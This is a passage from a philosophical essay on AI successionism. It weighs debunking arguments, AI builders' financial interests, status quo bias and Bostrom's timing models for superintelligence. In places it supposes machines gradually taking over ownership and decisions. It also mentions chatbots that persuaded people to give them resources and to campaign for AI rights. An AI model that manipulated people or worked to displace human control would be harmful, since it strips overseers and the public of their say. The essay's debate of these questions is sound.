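A successionist can avoid both problems by saying that he just likes the idea of AI successors. Richard Sutton sometimes comes close to this when he says that a lot depends on how one feels about change. Someone else might feel about a machine he helped build the way Panickssery feels about her children. She could tell him that she doesn't share his preference. But she has said that her own came from biology and kept it anyway, so she can't say that the origin of his discredits it, and the debunking argument favors neither of them.

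Many pro-human people are as exposed to debunking as the successionists who talk about objective value. Most participants in Coleman's surveys judged that human extinction would be *bad*, and most opponents of AI in the moralization study seemed to be expressing a moral conviction rather than a taste. Anyone who thinks extinction would be bad regardless of what people want is making a claim about value, and a debunker can ask where that claim came from. So people in either camp are protected from debunking only if they claim little about value.

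People who have made a claim can't always protect their preference from debunking by withdrawing the claim. Suppose a violinist wants an old violin because she believes it is a Stradivarius. When she finds out it isn't, she may say that she always liked the sound. If that is true, she will still want it at a tenth of the price. But if she wanted it only for the name, she has no other reason to want it. Similarly, a man who wanted humans to survive because he thought only humans could be conscious might stop wanting this if he lost that belief.

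A successionist would usually lose more by claiming only a preference. He asks other people to accept the end of their species on the grounds that it would be better. If he drops that claim, he is asking them to accept their replacement because he would like it.

### What a preference gives to other people

Panickssery has a milder version of the same difficulty. A preference for liquorice needs no defence because it doesn't affect anyone else, but a preference about who inherits the Earth affects everyone. She must either persuade people who don't share her preference or get her way without persuading them.

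Panickssery may not be able to give successionists a reason to help her. Williams was a leading defender of internalism about reasons, the view that you have a reason to do something only if it would serve some desire or aim of yours. In an example from Cosker-Rowland, you don't enjoy classical music, none of your friends is going to a particular concert, and going would serve no other aim you have, so internalism implies that you have no reason to go. On this view, Panickssery's wish for human descendants gives a successionist no reason to help her unless helping would serve some aim of his. He probably has several such aims, because most people care about their families or about getting along with their neighbours, but an AI system might have none of them.

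Critics also attack Williams's internalism. In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) defends him against Peter Singer and Julian Savulescu. Savulescu, whose principle about choosing children Derek Shiller extended to machines, objects that internalism is disputable, that species membership is arbitrary, and that Williams underestimates how much speciesism resembles racism and sexism.

The comparison with racism is harder to answer when the attitude is only a preference. A racist might also say that he just prefers his race and doesn't think it is better. Few of us would accept that defence or care much whether evolution had given him the preference. We would object to what he wanted to do to other people. If the same objection applies to someone who puts humans before conscious machines, she can't answer it by saying that her preference isn't a belief.

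Some opponents of succession claim that people are entitled to pursue goals simply because they have them, without justifying them in objective terms. On this view, you may defend your own part of the universe even if someone has proved that another use of it would be better. But if everyone may pursue goals without justifying them, so may the founders of AI companies, whose goal is to build very powerful machines. The machines may then pursue their own goals, which could include taking over. The entitlement would therefore permit every step towards the outcome these opponents want to prevent.

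A defender could narrow the entitlement to cover protecting what you have but not taking what belongs to others. That would rule out a violent takeover, but not a gradual one in which machines came to own and decide nearly everything without violating anyone's property rights. The narrower entitlement is also a moral rule, and someone who asserts it holds a belief about right and wrong, which a debunking argument can target.

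One of Panickssery's readers writes that final goals need no justification because they just exist "and have moral weight in virtue of existing". He seems right that they exist without needing justification, but saying that they have moral weight goes beyond preference and makes a claim about morality. If that claim is true of Panickssery's goals, it is also true of a successionist's.

The two sides could also bargain instead of looking for reasons. Another reader proposes giving people with ordinary values everything within a billion light years and leaving the rest of the reachable universe to those with impartial and more exotic values. This might suit Panickssery, who needs humans to exist, but not everywhere. It would not suit people whose preferences are about what happens anywhere in the universe. As yet another reader argues, you can't compensate someone for factory farms in one part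 of the universe by filling another part with vegans. The same applies to someone who can't bear the thought of suffering machines or of a galaxy without human voices.

### Criticizing a wish by its origin

Even a bare preference is open to some criticism. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt calls a desire rational if the person would still have it after repeatedly and vividly bringing to mind all the relevant facts available. A boy bitten by a dog may grow up disliking all dogs. If he would lose the dislike by dwelling on how friendly most dogs are, Brandt would call it irrational, even though it is not a belief and so cannot be false.

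For the pro-human preference, the relevant facts would include what the successors were like. One reader says that before accepting any successor, he would want to meet it and find that it gave him the joy he gets from watching a child play and learn. He thinks we could possibly make beings more lovable than we are. Panickssery accepts very gradual change, in which each generation comes from the last and endorses the next, as when our ancestors slowly became human. She might even accept uploading her family to a computer and letting their descendants evolve there very fast, if the simulation was faithful and everyone in it lived a full life. But she compares replacement to an imagined case in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and good, then peacefully sterilize the chimps and take over.

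Another reader took such concessions to mean that she is already a sort of successionist and is "merely talking price". That is unfair, because she cares about descent, and the llamas don't descend from the chimps. But her answers suggest that her preference, once she thinks it through, is less about human biology than it first appears.

Brandt's test lets desires pass too easily when they are hard to change. If evolution hardwired a preference for our own kind, no amount of vivid thinking may shift it, so passing the test would do little to justify it. It helps to also ask whether the person would still want to have the preference once she knew its origin. A reader told Panickssery that he has a hardwired preference for hurting people who oppose him, and that he works hard to set it aside. Someone objected that this urge interferes with our other aims, whereas we can prefer humans without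 sacrificing anything else. The reader disagreed because he also wants happiness in every kind of being and a great variety of minds, and a world that excluded sentient machines might have less of both.

Street leaves room for this kind of criticism. On her view, a man who thinks that membership of some out-group is a reason to treat a person worse is mistaken if that judgment wouldn't survive comparison with the rest of his values. The result can differ from person to person, so a preference for humans might survive for Panickssery but not for a reader who values variety more. A preference for machines can be tested in the same way, and it would be unlikely to survive for anyone who loves his children and expects them to be alive when the machines take over.

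We can also criticize a preference if it came from manipulation. Cosker-Rowland remarks that you lose your justification for a belief if you learn that you hold it only because someone hypnotized you a few weeks ago. Wishes are less simple. If the hypnotist gave you a taste for liquorice, you might not mind and keep eating it. But if he made you want to leave him your house, you would try to get rid of the wish, because it serves him at the expense of things you care about.

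If a chatbot had talked someone into wanting AI successors, that wish would resemble the wish about the house. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* mentions AI systems that spread such ideas, though most successionists seem to have got their views from people. Loyalty to humanity usually comes from parents and teachers who benefit from it, but the child who learns it is human and benefits too. A politician who stirred up hatred of machines to win an election would be more like the hypnotist than like those parents and teachers.

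Kulveit's main explanation, relief from guilt and dread, does not involve manipulation, because nobody need have intended it. A widower might take up gardening to cope with his grief and find ten years later that he loves it. Nobody would tell him to stop because of how it began. An AI developer who came to want machine successors because the thought was soothing could be in the same position. He could test this by picturing in detail what the end of humanity would mean for the people he knows, and then imagining that he had no guilt to relieve. If he no longer wanted the successors, the wish was only a way of feeling better. The defender of humanity can try a similar exercise by imagining that she had no fear of AI and asking whether she would still mind who came after us.

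All these tests rely on what people would want after reflection, and reflection changes people. One of Panickssery's readers says he fought for months against changes that horrified his younger self, now fully endorses them, and expects to go through more. People who oppose succession today might spend thirty years among charming machines and end up wanting to leave the world to them. They might have learned that the machines deserved it, but the companies that made the machines would also have had thirty years to make them charming.

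## Do the AI builders' interests make one side less trustworthy?

Companies that sell AI would have a reason to make it charming even if nobody there cared about succession. Critics of successionism often point to this kind of interest. People who earn their living or win admiration by building ever more powerful AI have a motive to believe that it would be fine for AI to replace humans. Most people who want a human future have no such career to protect. If money and standing have distorted the successionists' judgment, we should trust it less than their opponents'.

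The money at stake is large enough to tempt people. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*, reported for the Associated Press that Anthropic and some of its existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each in November 2026. The sale raised $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. It allowed employees to start selling their vested shares, which will make many of them millionaires, and it could add billions to the fortunes of co-founders Dario and Daniela Amodei. Anthropic has also committed to spending $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the coming years, so its managers would find it very expensive to decide that they shouldn't be building AI.

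It is much less clear how many of the people with this stake are successionists. The writer Jasmine Sun interviews researchers at the leading AI labs, off the record, about how they expect AI to change the world. She told the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours that what she calls "successionist-lite" views are niche among the people she meets, but that she has heard them from prominent people. At a conference workshop, one man told her that while everyone else worried about what would happen to humans, he worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be in charge. Another told her he was far more interested in what AI systems would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year.

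Sun and Jaron Lanier both think that the believers are few but influential, though neither gives a count. The accusation is therefore about the motives of a small, mostly anonymous group, and its critics have to guess those motives.

### What taking a side does to judgment

Experiments on lawsuits show how easily an interest can distort someone's judgment. In 1993 George Loewenstein and his colleagues gave 160 students the same file on a real collision between a car and a motorcycle, and randomly assigned each student to play either the injured motorcyclist, who was suing for $100,000, or the driver. The students guessed how much a judge had awarded, said what a fair settlement would be, and then negotiated in pairs. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) reports that the motorcyclists' guesses about the award were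 $14,527 higher on average than the drivers', and their idea of a fair settlement was $17,709 higher. Both differences are large compared with the actual award of $30,560.

A 1995 version tested whether the bias comes from the way people read the evidence. Half the students learned which side they were on before they read the file, and the other half only afterwards. Autor (2006) explains in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* that it should be easier to slant your reading of a file than to revise a fair estimate you have already made. Students who knew their side first did reach fewer settlements. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* and found a much smaller effect in the same direction, though one of their statistical analyses favoured no effect at all. They found that whatever effect there was came from the way students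 weighed the legal arguments.

If this is right, it matters when a successionist formed his view. A researcher who joined an AI company before asking himself whether machines should replace us is like the students who knew their side before they opened the file. Someone who made up his mind years before he had anything to gain is more like the other students, and his salary is a weaker reason to distrust him.

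Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tested a way to reduce the bias. They had 98 MBA students negotiate the same lawsuit in pairs. In the control pairs, the plaintiff's guess about the award was $21,783 higher on average than the defendant's, and 35% of the pairs failed to settle. When the researchers first asked students to list the weaknesses in their own case, the gap fell to $4,676 and only 4% failed to settle. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had made no difference. People expected their opponents to have it but thought that they themselves were immune.

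Listing weaknesses seems to reduce bias less in value judgments than in predictions. Stark and Milyavsky gave the case to 468 law students, who acted as lawyers for one side or the other. Listing weaknesses made the students' predictions of the award less biased, but their judgments of what would be fair stayed partisan. The dispute over AI successors is mostly about what would be good, which is closer to judging fairness than to predicting an award. So a developer who lists the objections to succession might become better informed about the debate without becoming more impartial.

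But these experiments don't favour the pro-human side as much as they may seem. The amounts at stake were tiny. In the 1995 version, Autor notes, $10,000 in the lawsuit was worth one dollar to the students. The law students represented an imaginary client and could earn money only by predicting the award accurately. Being on a side was apparently enough to bias them, and people who campaign for a human future are on a side too. The gap between plaintiffs and defendants also doesn't show which group was further from a fair figure.

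### The lesson from drug trials

The evidence from medicine involves real money, and there the bias clearly favours one side. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, covers 75 papers that compared studies of drugs and medical devices according to who paid for them. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. So if 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, we would expect about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones to do so. (The reviewers rate the evidence for the first figure as moderate in quality and for the second as low.)

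The standard checks for bad methods didn't explain the difference. Sponsored studies did no worse on most of these checks and did better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who got which treatment). However, their conclusions agreed with their results less often.

Company-sponsored drug trials are a problem for C. S. Lewis's advice to check the sum and ignore the motives of whoever did it. A reader can check everything in a published trial and still miss the sponsor's influence, perhaps because the company chose a weak rival drug for comparison or did not publish other results. This is much less of a concern with a philosophical argument such as Derek Shiller's, because its premises are all on the page.

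Besides offering arguments, builders make claims about their systems, such as whether a model shows any sign of consciousness or would treat humans decently if it were in charge. Outsiders often can't check these claims because the companies hold the evidence. Builders' financial interest is a good reason to discount their assurances on these questions.

### Which beliefs pay?

A drug company wants researchers to conclude that its drug works. An AI company's interests are less specific, because they are served by any belief that permits building AI. The most common such belief Sun hears is that AI carries real risks, but that if it goes well it will end disease and make everyone much richer. Many researchers also think that somebody will build superintelligence regardless, so they may as well be there to make it safer. Some add that they want a share of the profits. Sun has met many young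 people who fear that anyone without equity in an AI company will end up in a "permanent underclass", and a friend at Berkeley told her that about half of her PhD cohort was graduating early to work at the labs.

A researcher can hold any of these beliefs and still want humans to run the world. The beliefs relieve Kulveit's builder's dilemma as well as successionism does, and they are much better for business. Anyone who bought Anthropic shares at $83 presumably hoped that people would be alive to receive the company's future profits. An executive who announced that human extinction would be acceptable would alarm customers and give politicians a reason to shut the company down.

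The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is a good example of how a financial interest usually works. In June 2023 he published a manifesto that Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*, describes as telling people to stop "freaking out" about AI. According to Aktagon's summary, *Why AI Will Save the World* (2026), he called the fear that AI will kill us a category error, because AI is math and code and doesn't want anything. He claimed that the danger was imaginary, not that our deaths would be acceptable, and the first claim is more natural for an investor to believe. So the profit motive explains complacency about risk much better than it explains welcoming AI successors.

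The desire for status explains successionism somewhat better. Sun says that "doomer" has become an insult among Silicon Valley's startups, and that people now compete to sound careless, which she calls vice signalling. One company, Mechanize, advertises that it will automate all human labour. In these circles, someone who says he hopes humans will lose control may win admiration for his daring. Sun's interviewer suspected that such people were mostly posturing. If so, there may be no belief to debunk, although Sun thinks that even jokes of this kind affect where talented people choose to work. Outside these circles, the same remark would lower a person's status, which is why the guests at Dan Faggella's symposium didn't want Vox to name them.

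Many of the best-known successionists also don't build the most powerful AI systems. Landymore points out that Richard Sutton neither runs a big technology company nor designs its models. Faggella studies the AI market, and Shiller made his case in a philosophy journal. Sutton and Faggella may still gain attention from being known for the view, but so may people known for opposing it.

The experimenters also assigned students to a side at random, whereas people choose their jobs. Some successionists at the labs may have held the view before they joined, though their salaries may still discourage them from reconsidering it.

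### Arguing for your own replacement

A successionist can reply that his interests favor the pro-human side, since he and any children he has are human. If he argues for replacement anyway, he is testifying against his own interest, and we usually find such testimony more believable.

Suppose a chemist's employer will profit if a new drug goes on sale. If the drug is safe, she will call it safe 95% of the time and dangerous 5% of the time. If it is dangerous, the pressure on her will still lead her to call it safe 60% of the time and dangerous 40% of the time. When she says the drug is safe, the odds that it is safe rise by a factor of 95/60, or about 1.6. When she says it is dangerous, the odds that it is dangerous rise by a factor of 40/5, or 8. She is equally biased in both cases, but the report that hurts her employer is about five times as strong as evidence.

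A successionist's testimony is probably not like the chemist's warning. The chemist puts at risk a salary that he receives every month and doesn't have to share. The successionist approves of the end of humanity, which may be generations away and would be a loss shared by everyone, and his approval does very little to bring it closer. He may also gain a career or an audience now.

However, if his personal stake in humanity's survival is too remote to make his testimony brave, his opponents' testimony isn't selfish either, because their stake is just as remote. If AI were going to kill everyone next year, his opponents would have an obvious selfish motive, but anyone who still welcomed successors would deserve some credit for sincerity.

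People inside the AI companies have spoken more clearly against their own interests, but what they said supports a different conclusion. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic to warn the public. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) quotes him as saying that the people building AI believe it could kill us all by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), said Coxon was right. Fortune (2026) reports that he put the chance above 10% within the next decade and added that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He said this while working there, about ten weeks before the share sale.

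Some outsiders dismiss such warnings as advertising, because saying that a product could end the world implies that it is very powerful. Coxon denied that it was a marketing stunt, and his denial is more credible because he gave up his job. Both men were warning of a danger, not judging whether AI systems would make good successors. Their warnings show that someone can work at an AI company, with a great deal of money at stake, and still regard human extinction as a catastrophe.

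### Baptists and bootleggers

The safety side faces accusations of self-interest too. Andreessen (2023) divides the people who want to restrict AI into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers". The terms come from Prohibition, which some American Baptists supported because they thought alcohol was wicked, and which bootleggers welcomed because they made money selling it illegally. In the case of AI, the Baptists sincerely believe the technology is dangerous, while the bootleggers expect to profit from restrictions, for example because a large company can afford to comply with rules that would ruin its smaller competitors. Critics make a similar charge against safety groups, whose funding and influence depend on other people taking the danger seriously.

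Andreessen invests in technology companies, so he has an interest too, though that doesn't make him wrong. A group whose donors fear AI has some reason to prefer alarming results. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raises this sort of worry about a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which produced headlines about a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Finding out whether there is a general bias would require comparing many surveys by safety groups with surveys by others, as Cochrane did with drug trials.

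The bootlegger charge is also too easy to make. Ortutay reports that Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. A critic could say he wanted to protect Anthropic's lead. If he had called for the industry to speed up, the same critic could have said he wanted to sell more AI. An accusation that fits whatever a person says gives no reason to believe one statement over the other.

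Even if the charge is well founded, it applies mainly to beliefs about danger. A campaigner may exaggerate the chance that AI will kill everyone because her salary depends on it, but that wouldn't explain why she thinks it would be *bad* if everyone died. Most of the people in Coleman's surveys who said that extinction would be bad have no career in AI safety. This gives the pro-human side a small advantage, because few of its members have a professional interest that could bias them. But they may have other biases, and nobody knows how many successionists have a professional interest.

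### Listening to people and letting them decide

A conflict of interest can be a reason to discount what someone says, and it can also be a reason not to let them decide. Suppose a surgeon recommends an operation for which he will earn a large fee, and his patient is terrified of surgery. His fee might make him too keen to operate, and her fear might make her too reluctant. Even if the two biases are equally strong, so that neither person is a better judge of whether the operation is a good idea, the surgeon still needs her consent to operate.

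Courts often use the second rule. A judge who owns shares in a company should not hear a case against it, even if everyone who knows her expects a fair verdict. Nobody has to prove that the shares would influence her, because the rule is about her authority to decide the case.

This second use matters more for AI, because the builders can act on their views in ways that most people can't. Sun thinks outsiders underestimate how few people shape the most advanced AI, and therefore how much those people's beliefs can matter. In its early years, the AI company DeepMind was running out of money because investors saw no business plan. Then Luke Nosek of the venture capital firm Founders Fund backed it, mostly because he believed that human-level AI was possible and would be extraordinary.

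In the interview highlights by Qureshi, Sun says that ordinary people know nobody at an AI lab and have no real way to influence one, so they protest against data centres and boo graduation speakers. When factories automated in the twentieth century, many of their workers had unions that could bargain over wages and safety, but most office workers today have nothing similar.

Even if the debunking explanations are equally good and the two camps are equally likely to be wrong, a company founder's mistake could be much more dangerous than a schoolteacher's. A schoolteacher who wrongly thinks that only humans matter can vote and argue with her friends, while a founder who wrongly thinks that humans are expendable can help to build what replaces them. That is a reason to limit what the founder may decide alone, even if nobody can show that he is biased.

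A successionist might object that everyone has a stake in this decision, so nobody can step aside as the judge does. That is true, but it doesn't follow that the builders should decide. When four siblings inherit a house, they all have a stake in it, and they all get a say in whether to sell it, even if only one of them has the keys.

The objection that machines would get no say is harder to answer. If AI systems are conscious, or soon will be, then asking only humans about the future might be like asking only slaveholders about abolition. That is a reason to have someone represent the machines, but the companies that own them would be a bad choice. Anthropic's investors paid for a business that sells the work of its AI systems, and that business would be worth much less if the systems had a right to refuse the work or keep what they earned. The builders' financial interests therefore conflict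 with the interests of conscious machines as well as those of other people.

Even with this limit, people should still listen to the builders, who know more about AI than almost anyone else. They can be heard as a court hears expert witnesses, who give evidence but don't sit on the jury. The limit also applies to builders on the human side, so a founder who wanted machines to serve humanity forever would need other people's agreement just as much as one who wanted machines to succeed humanity. If people heard from everyone and still chose AI successors, the builders' conflict of interest would be no objection to that choice.

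## Should existing people get the benefit of the doubt?

Nobody has made that choice yet, so people need a rule for the meantime. One candidate is a default presumption that existing people keep the future unless successionists meet a burden of proof. This would settle what to do while nobody knows whether succession would be bad, without making it any more likely that it would be. The presumption of innocence works in much the same way, since an acquittal for lack of evidence doesn't mean that the defendant probably didn't do it.

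People who want a presumption in favor of existing people have at least four reasons for it. Jan Kulveit briefly gives three of them at the end of *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, but they are worth separating because different things would defeat each one.

One reason to give existing people the benefit of the doubt is that they have rights and haven't agreed to be replaced. Kulveit calls this basic legitimacy. Most humans want their children to inherit the future, he writes, so the main ways to bring about succession are force and trickery. This reason would no longer apply if everyone freely agreed.

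Extinction is also permanent. If humans keep the future and this turns out to be a mistake, they can still hand it over later, whereas nobody could correct the opposite mistake. (Machines with good records of human DNA might make new humans, if they cared to, but they couldn't bring back the people who had died.)

Kulveit adds that we don't understand consciousness, meaning or value very well, so replacing humanity might destroy things we haven't yet learned to recognize. Humans and some other animals are the only beings we can be fairly sure are conscious. If consciousness is what matters and the machines turned out to have none, a galaxy full of them would be worthless. Better science could remove this worry.

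The remaining reason comes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, whose *Rescuing conservatism* (2011) argues for a bias towards keeping valuable things, even when we could replace them with something more valuable. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates the idea with Michelangelo's *David*. If Michelangelo could destroy the statue and use its unique material to make an *Eve* that everyone agreed would be more beautiful, Cohen would still keep the *David*, because he thinks we should value the statue itself and not only its beauty. He also thinks we can value a thing for its relation to us, as a woman might value her old wedding dress. Both ideas apply to humans, who are valuable creatures and are also us. Cohen wouldn't even want to remove all our bad features, because they are part of what we are.

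He conceded that a large enough gain could outweigh this bias, and that justice always does. Still, the bias is the only one of the four reasons that would count against replacement even if everyone had agreed to it and we knew the successors would be better.

### Is it just a liking for things as they are?

A successionist can try to debunk the presumption. People tend to prefer whatever they already have, and *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) calls this status quo bias when it is irrational. In one experiment it describes, researchers gave students either a decorated mug or a large bar of chocolate for filling in a questionnaire, then let them swap. About 90% kept what they had, although the gifts were assigned at random. Some students may have grown fond of their mugs, which isn't irrational.

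A survey of electricity customers in California is harder to explain that way. One group had much more reliable service than the other, and both chose between the same six combinations of reliability and price. Among customers with reliable service, 60.2% wanted to keep it, and only 5.7% preferred the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Among customers with less reliable service, 58.3% wanted to keep it, and 5.8% preferred the more reliable service. A bias like this would favour human control of the future merely because humans have it now, so it is a good candidate for an off-track process.

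Bostrom and Ord offer a way to detect the bias. Their main example is a safe method of raising human intelligence, which many people think would have bad consequences overall. The reversal test goes as follows:

1. Someone judges that it would be bad to raise the level of something.
2. Ask her whether it would be good to lower it.
3. If she thinks that would be bad too, ask her why the present level is better than the levels on either side of it.
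4. If she has no good answer, suspect status quo bias.

The test works because, of all the levels intelligence might have had, only a few can be better than the levels just above and below them, and it would be quite a coincidence if ours were one of those few. Sometimes there is a good reason to keep things as they are, though. The human heart is probably about the right size for the body, because evolution would have selected against hearts that were much too large or too small. Switching from American units to the metric system may be more trouble than it is worth, even if the metric system is better. A person might also say that a change is too risky, or that creating better people does nothing for the people who already exist. Bostrom and Ord think none of these replies justifies opposing greater intelligence.

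To apply the test to human control of the future, we need a quantity that can rise or fall, such as the share of important decisions that AI systems make. Suppose a woman thinks this share shouldn't rise. She passes the test if she would like it to fall. But if she thinks the present share is exactly right, she needs to explain why, especially if she thought the same of the share five years ago, when it was much lower.

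The test has less force against someone who opposes handing over *everything*. Bostrom and Ord say in a note that it is less conclusive about very large changes, because a wide range of levels is more likely than a narrow one to contain a good stopping point. Human control is also still near its maximum, and it is no coincidence when the best level of something is its maximum or minimum. For example, the best number of murders is zero, and people in a town with no murders wouldn't be suspected of status quo bias for saying so.

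Bostrom and Ord also propose a second version, the double reversal test. In this scenario, a poison gets into the water supply and makes everyone slightly less intelligent, so people take a permanent gene therapy that exactly makes up for it. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave people cleverer than they ever were. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord conclude that taking the therapy would have been good even without the poison.

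Something similar could happen to human control. A disease could make people bad at governing, so that they let AI systems make just enough decisions to keep the world as well run as before. Then the disease could go away. If people would leave the machines in charge because things had never gone better, it is hard to see why they shouldn't put machines in charge today, without the disease. If they would take the decisions back because they want to run their own affairs, their reason can't be status quo bias, since machine control would by then be the status quo. People would probably give different answers, but anyone can ask herself the question.

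The idea that machines should replace humans, and not only govern them, can also be reversed. If conscious machines had always lived on Earth and someone proposed removing them to make room for humans, most people would probably object. If so, they want to protect whoever is already there, and the same presumption would protect any conscious AI systems that exist today from deletion.

### Which reasons survive?

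The argument from rights survives best. Bostrom and Ord restrict their test to judgments about consequences and leave open whether there are moral limits on how we may bring about good ones. Someone who says you may not kill her isn't claiming that the world currently has the ideal number of people. A successionist could look for another debunking explanation of the belief in a right to life, but he would undermine a right that also protects him.

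Cohen's conservatism faces a more serious objection. *Against Conservatism About Value* objects that the principle is little more than status quo bias turned into a theory. Nebel (2015) instead argues, in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, that if Cohen is right, it is worse to lose a valuable thing than to fail to gain an equally valuable one, so some of what psychologists call bias is rational. Nebel's example is Job. God lets Satan destroy Job's family and later gives him ten more children, but Job still has reason to wish he had kept the first ones.

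However, Nebel doesn't offer a new argument for Cohen's principle. If we believe the principle only because we are biased, we can't use it to show that the bias is rational. People don't want to preserve everything that already exists, which is some evidence that more than bias is involved. Nebel imagines a genie who could switch Britain to driving on the right without any cost or confusion, and many people would see no reason to keep driving on the left. Pugh and colleagues find it much easier to accept the destruction of a statue that Michelangelo finished recently than of the *David*, which people have admired for centuries. This difference seems to reflect respect for history, but a bias could also produce it, since Nebel notes that people tend to think better of things just because they have been around longer.

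A more modest version of the principle would be safer. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, points out that people grow attached to the valuable things in their lives, and that severing an attachment hurts. This gives us a reason to keep things that people are attached to, even if the attachment began with a bias, because the pain is real either way. But the reason lasts only as long as there are people who would feel the pain.

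Neither permanence nor ignorance is by itself a reason to favour existing people. Bostrom and Ord argue that uncertainty is a reason to leave things alone only if we expect more harm than good from a change. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of ours, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans. The tribe could not have foreseen poetry or humour, and we may be just as bad at foreseeing what AI successors would enjoy. A permanent change could also be permanently good, but if we might learn by waiting whether it would be good or bad, permanence and ignorance together are a strong reason to wait.

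### What an answer is worth

Some invented numbers show how strong. Suppose a person thinks successionism is as likely to be right as wrong. Handing over the future now gains 100 if it is right and loses 100 if it is wrong, so on average it is worth

0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 100 = 0.

Keeping the future human forever also counts as 0. She could instead wait, at a cost of 5, for an answer that is right 80% of the time, and hand over only if the answer favours it. If successionism is right, she has an 80% chance of gaining 100. If it is wrong, she has a 20% chance of handing over by mistake and losing 100. On average, waiting is worth

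(0.5 × 0.8 × 100) − (0.5 × 0.2 × 100) − 5 = 40 − 10 − 5 = 25.

So she should wait, even though she has no bias towards either side and the stakes are equal. The argument favours existing people only because they can hand over the future later but can't take it back once they have.

With these numbers, waiting is the best choice for anyone who puts the probability of successionism between 25% and 75%. A person who is surer of it than that should hand over at once, and a person who is surer that it is wrong should refuse without paying for an answer. This gives debunking a practical use. Suppose two opponents are each 95% confident, and good debunking arguments reduce each to 70%. They still disagree about succession, but they should now agree to wait. (Debunking doesn't always move people towards the middle, as the arithmetic of testimony showed.)

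In the example, she should wait only if waiting loses her no more than 30 and the answer is reliable enough. An answer that was right only 55% of the time would just make up for the loss from waiting, and one no better than a coin flip would make up for none of it.

It is not obvious where a good answer would come from. Kulveit hopes humans will become much wiser, both individually and together, and he accepts that a wiser humanity might decide on some kind of handover after reflection. But he warns against confusing progress in moral philosophy with progress in persuasion. Some chatbots have already persuaded people to give them resources and campaign for AI rights. If future systems could persuade people to support succession whether or not it was a good idea, that support would not be evidence either way.

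Waiting must also keep both options open. Suppose there is an even chance that the choice disappears before the answer arrives, because machines have taken over anyway or because a ban has become permanent. For someone at even odds, either outcome is worth 0 on average, so waiting is worth only 15 − 5, or 10. Kulveit quotes Matthew Barnett and two co-authors, who think the only real choice is whether to hasten the AI revolution or let others start it. If they are right, one country or company cannot keep both options open by waiting. A general agreement to wait might, but it could also last too long. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares this danger to that of a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water.

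### What existing people gain from speed

Bostrom's main argument is that waiting harms people alive now. About 170,000 of them die every day, and superintelligence might cure their diseases and reverse aging. So he thinks building it is more like having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill you than like playing Russian roulette.

He starts with a simple calculation. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, they could expect about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching it now raises life expectancy if

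(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%.

At a risk of exactly 97%, people would live another 42 years on average, two more than they have now. But that average combines a 97% chance of dying immediately with a 3% chance of living for well over a thousand years. Bostrom knows that few people would accept even a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. His later models give less weight to additional years the more a person already has, and under them, fairly short delays are still usually best.

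Bostrom's basic timing model shows why. Each year of waiting makes AI safer, but about 2.5% of people die of something else. If the risk starts at 20% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about eight months. It is a little over nine years if the risk starts at 50%, and zero if it starts at 5%. In other models, he assumes that safety research will go fastest once the real system exists and researchers can test it. He therefore suggests moving quickly to that point and being ready to pause there, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When he adds safety tests, the best plan is to launch if the tests go well and keep working if they don't, rather than to set a fixed date. This is the reasoning behind waiting for an answer, except that more is lost by waiting.

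None of this is an argument for succession, because every benefit Bostrom counts goes to people who already exist. He deliberately leaves out future generations and the moral status of digital minds. Impartial successionists have less reason to hurry than anyone. Bostrom notes that if we count everyone who might ever live, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. A fifty-year delay matters little on that view, but a woman who is 80 now would not live to see the end of it.

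Cohen's conservatism also gives some support to building superintelligence quickly. Pugh and colleagues point out that extending someone's life preserves something valuable, so a conservative of Cohen's kind should welcome it. The presumption therefore counts against replacing existing people and in favour of curing them. These aims conflict if people cannot get the cures without losing control. If a superintelligence would do as people asked, they could build it, live longer and put off the question of succession. If nobody could control it, launching it might hand it the future, and the cures would depend on its goodwill.

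The surgery comparison also leaves out consent. A patient with heart disease may take a large risk with his own life, but he can't impose that risk on his neighbours. Bostrom admits that people's interests differ, since the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to hurry than the young and comfortable. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* feared that people would quote the calculation to support acceleration, even though it assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. The reply was that the paper examines a single moral perspective, which may be only one part of a more plausible view. Olle Häggström, who at 58 has more reason to hurry than most people on Bostrom's reckoning, rejects the paper outright in *Full speed ahead* and calls accelerating AI in present circumstances "abhorrent".

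### How long does the presumption last?

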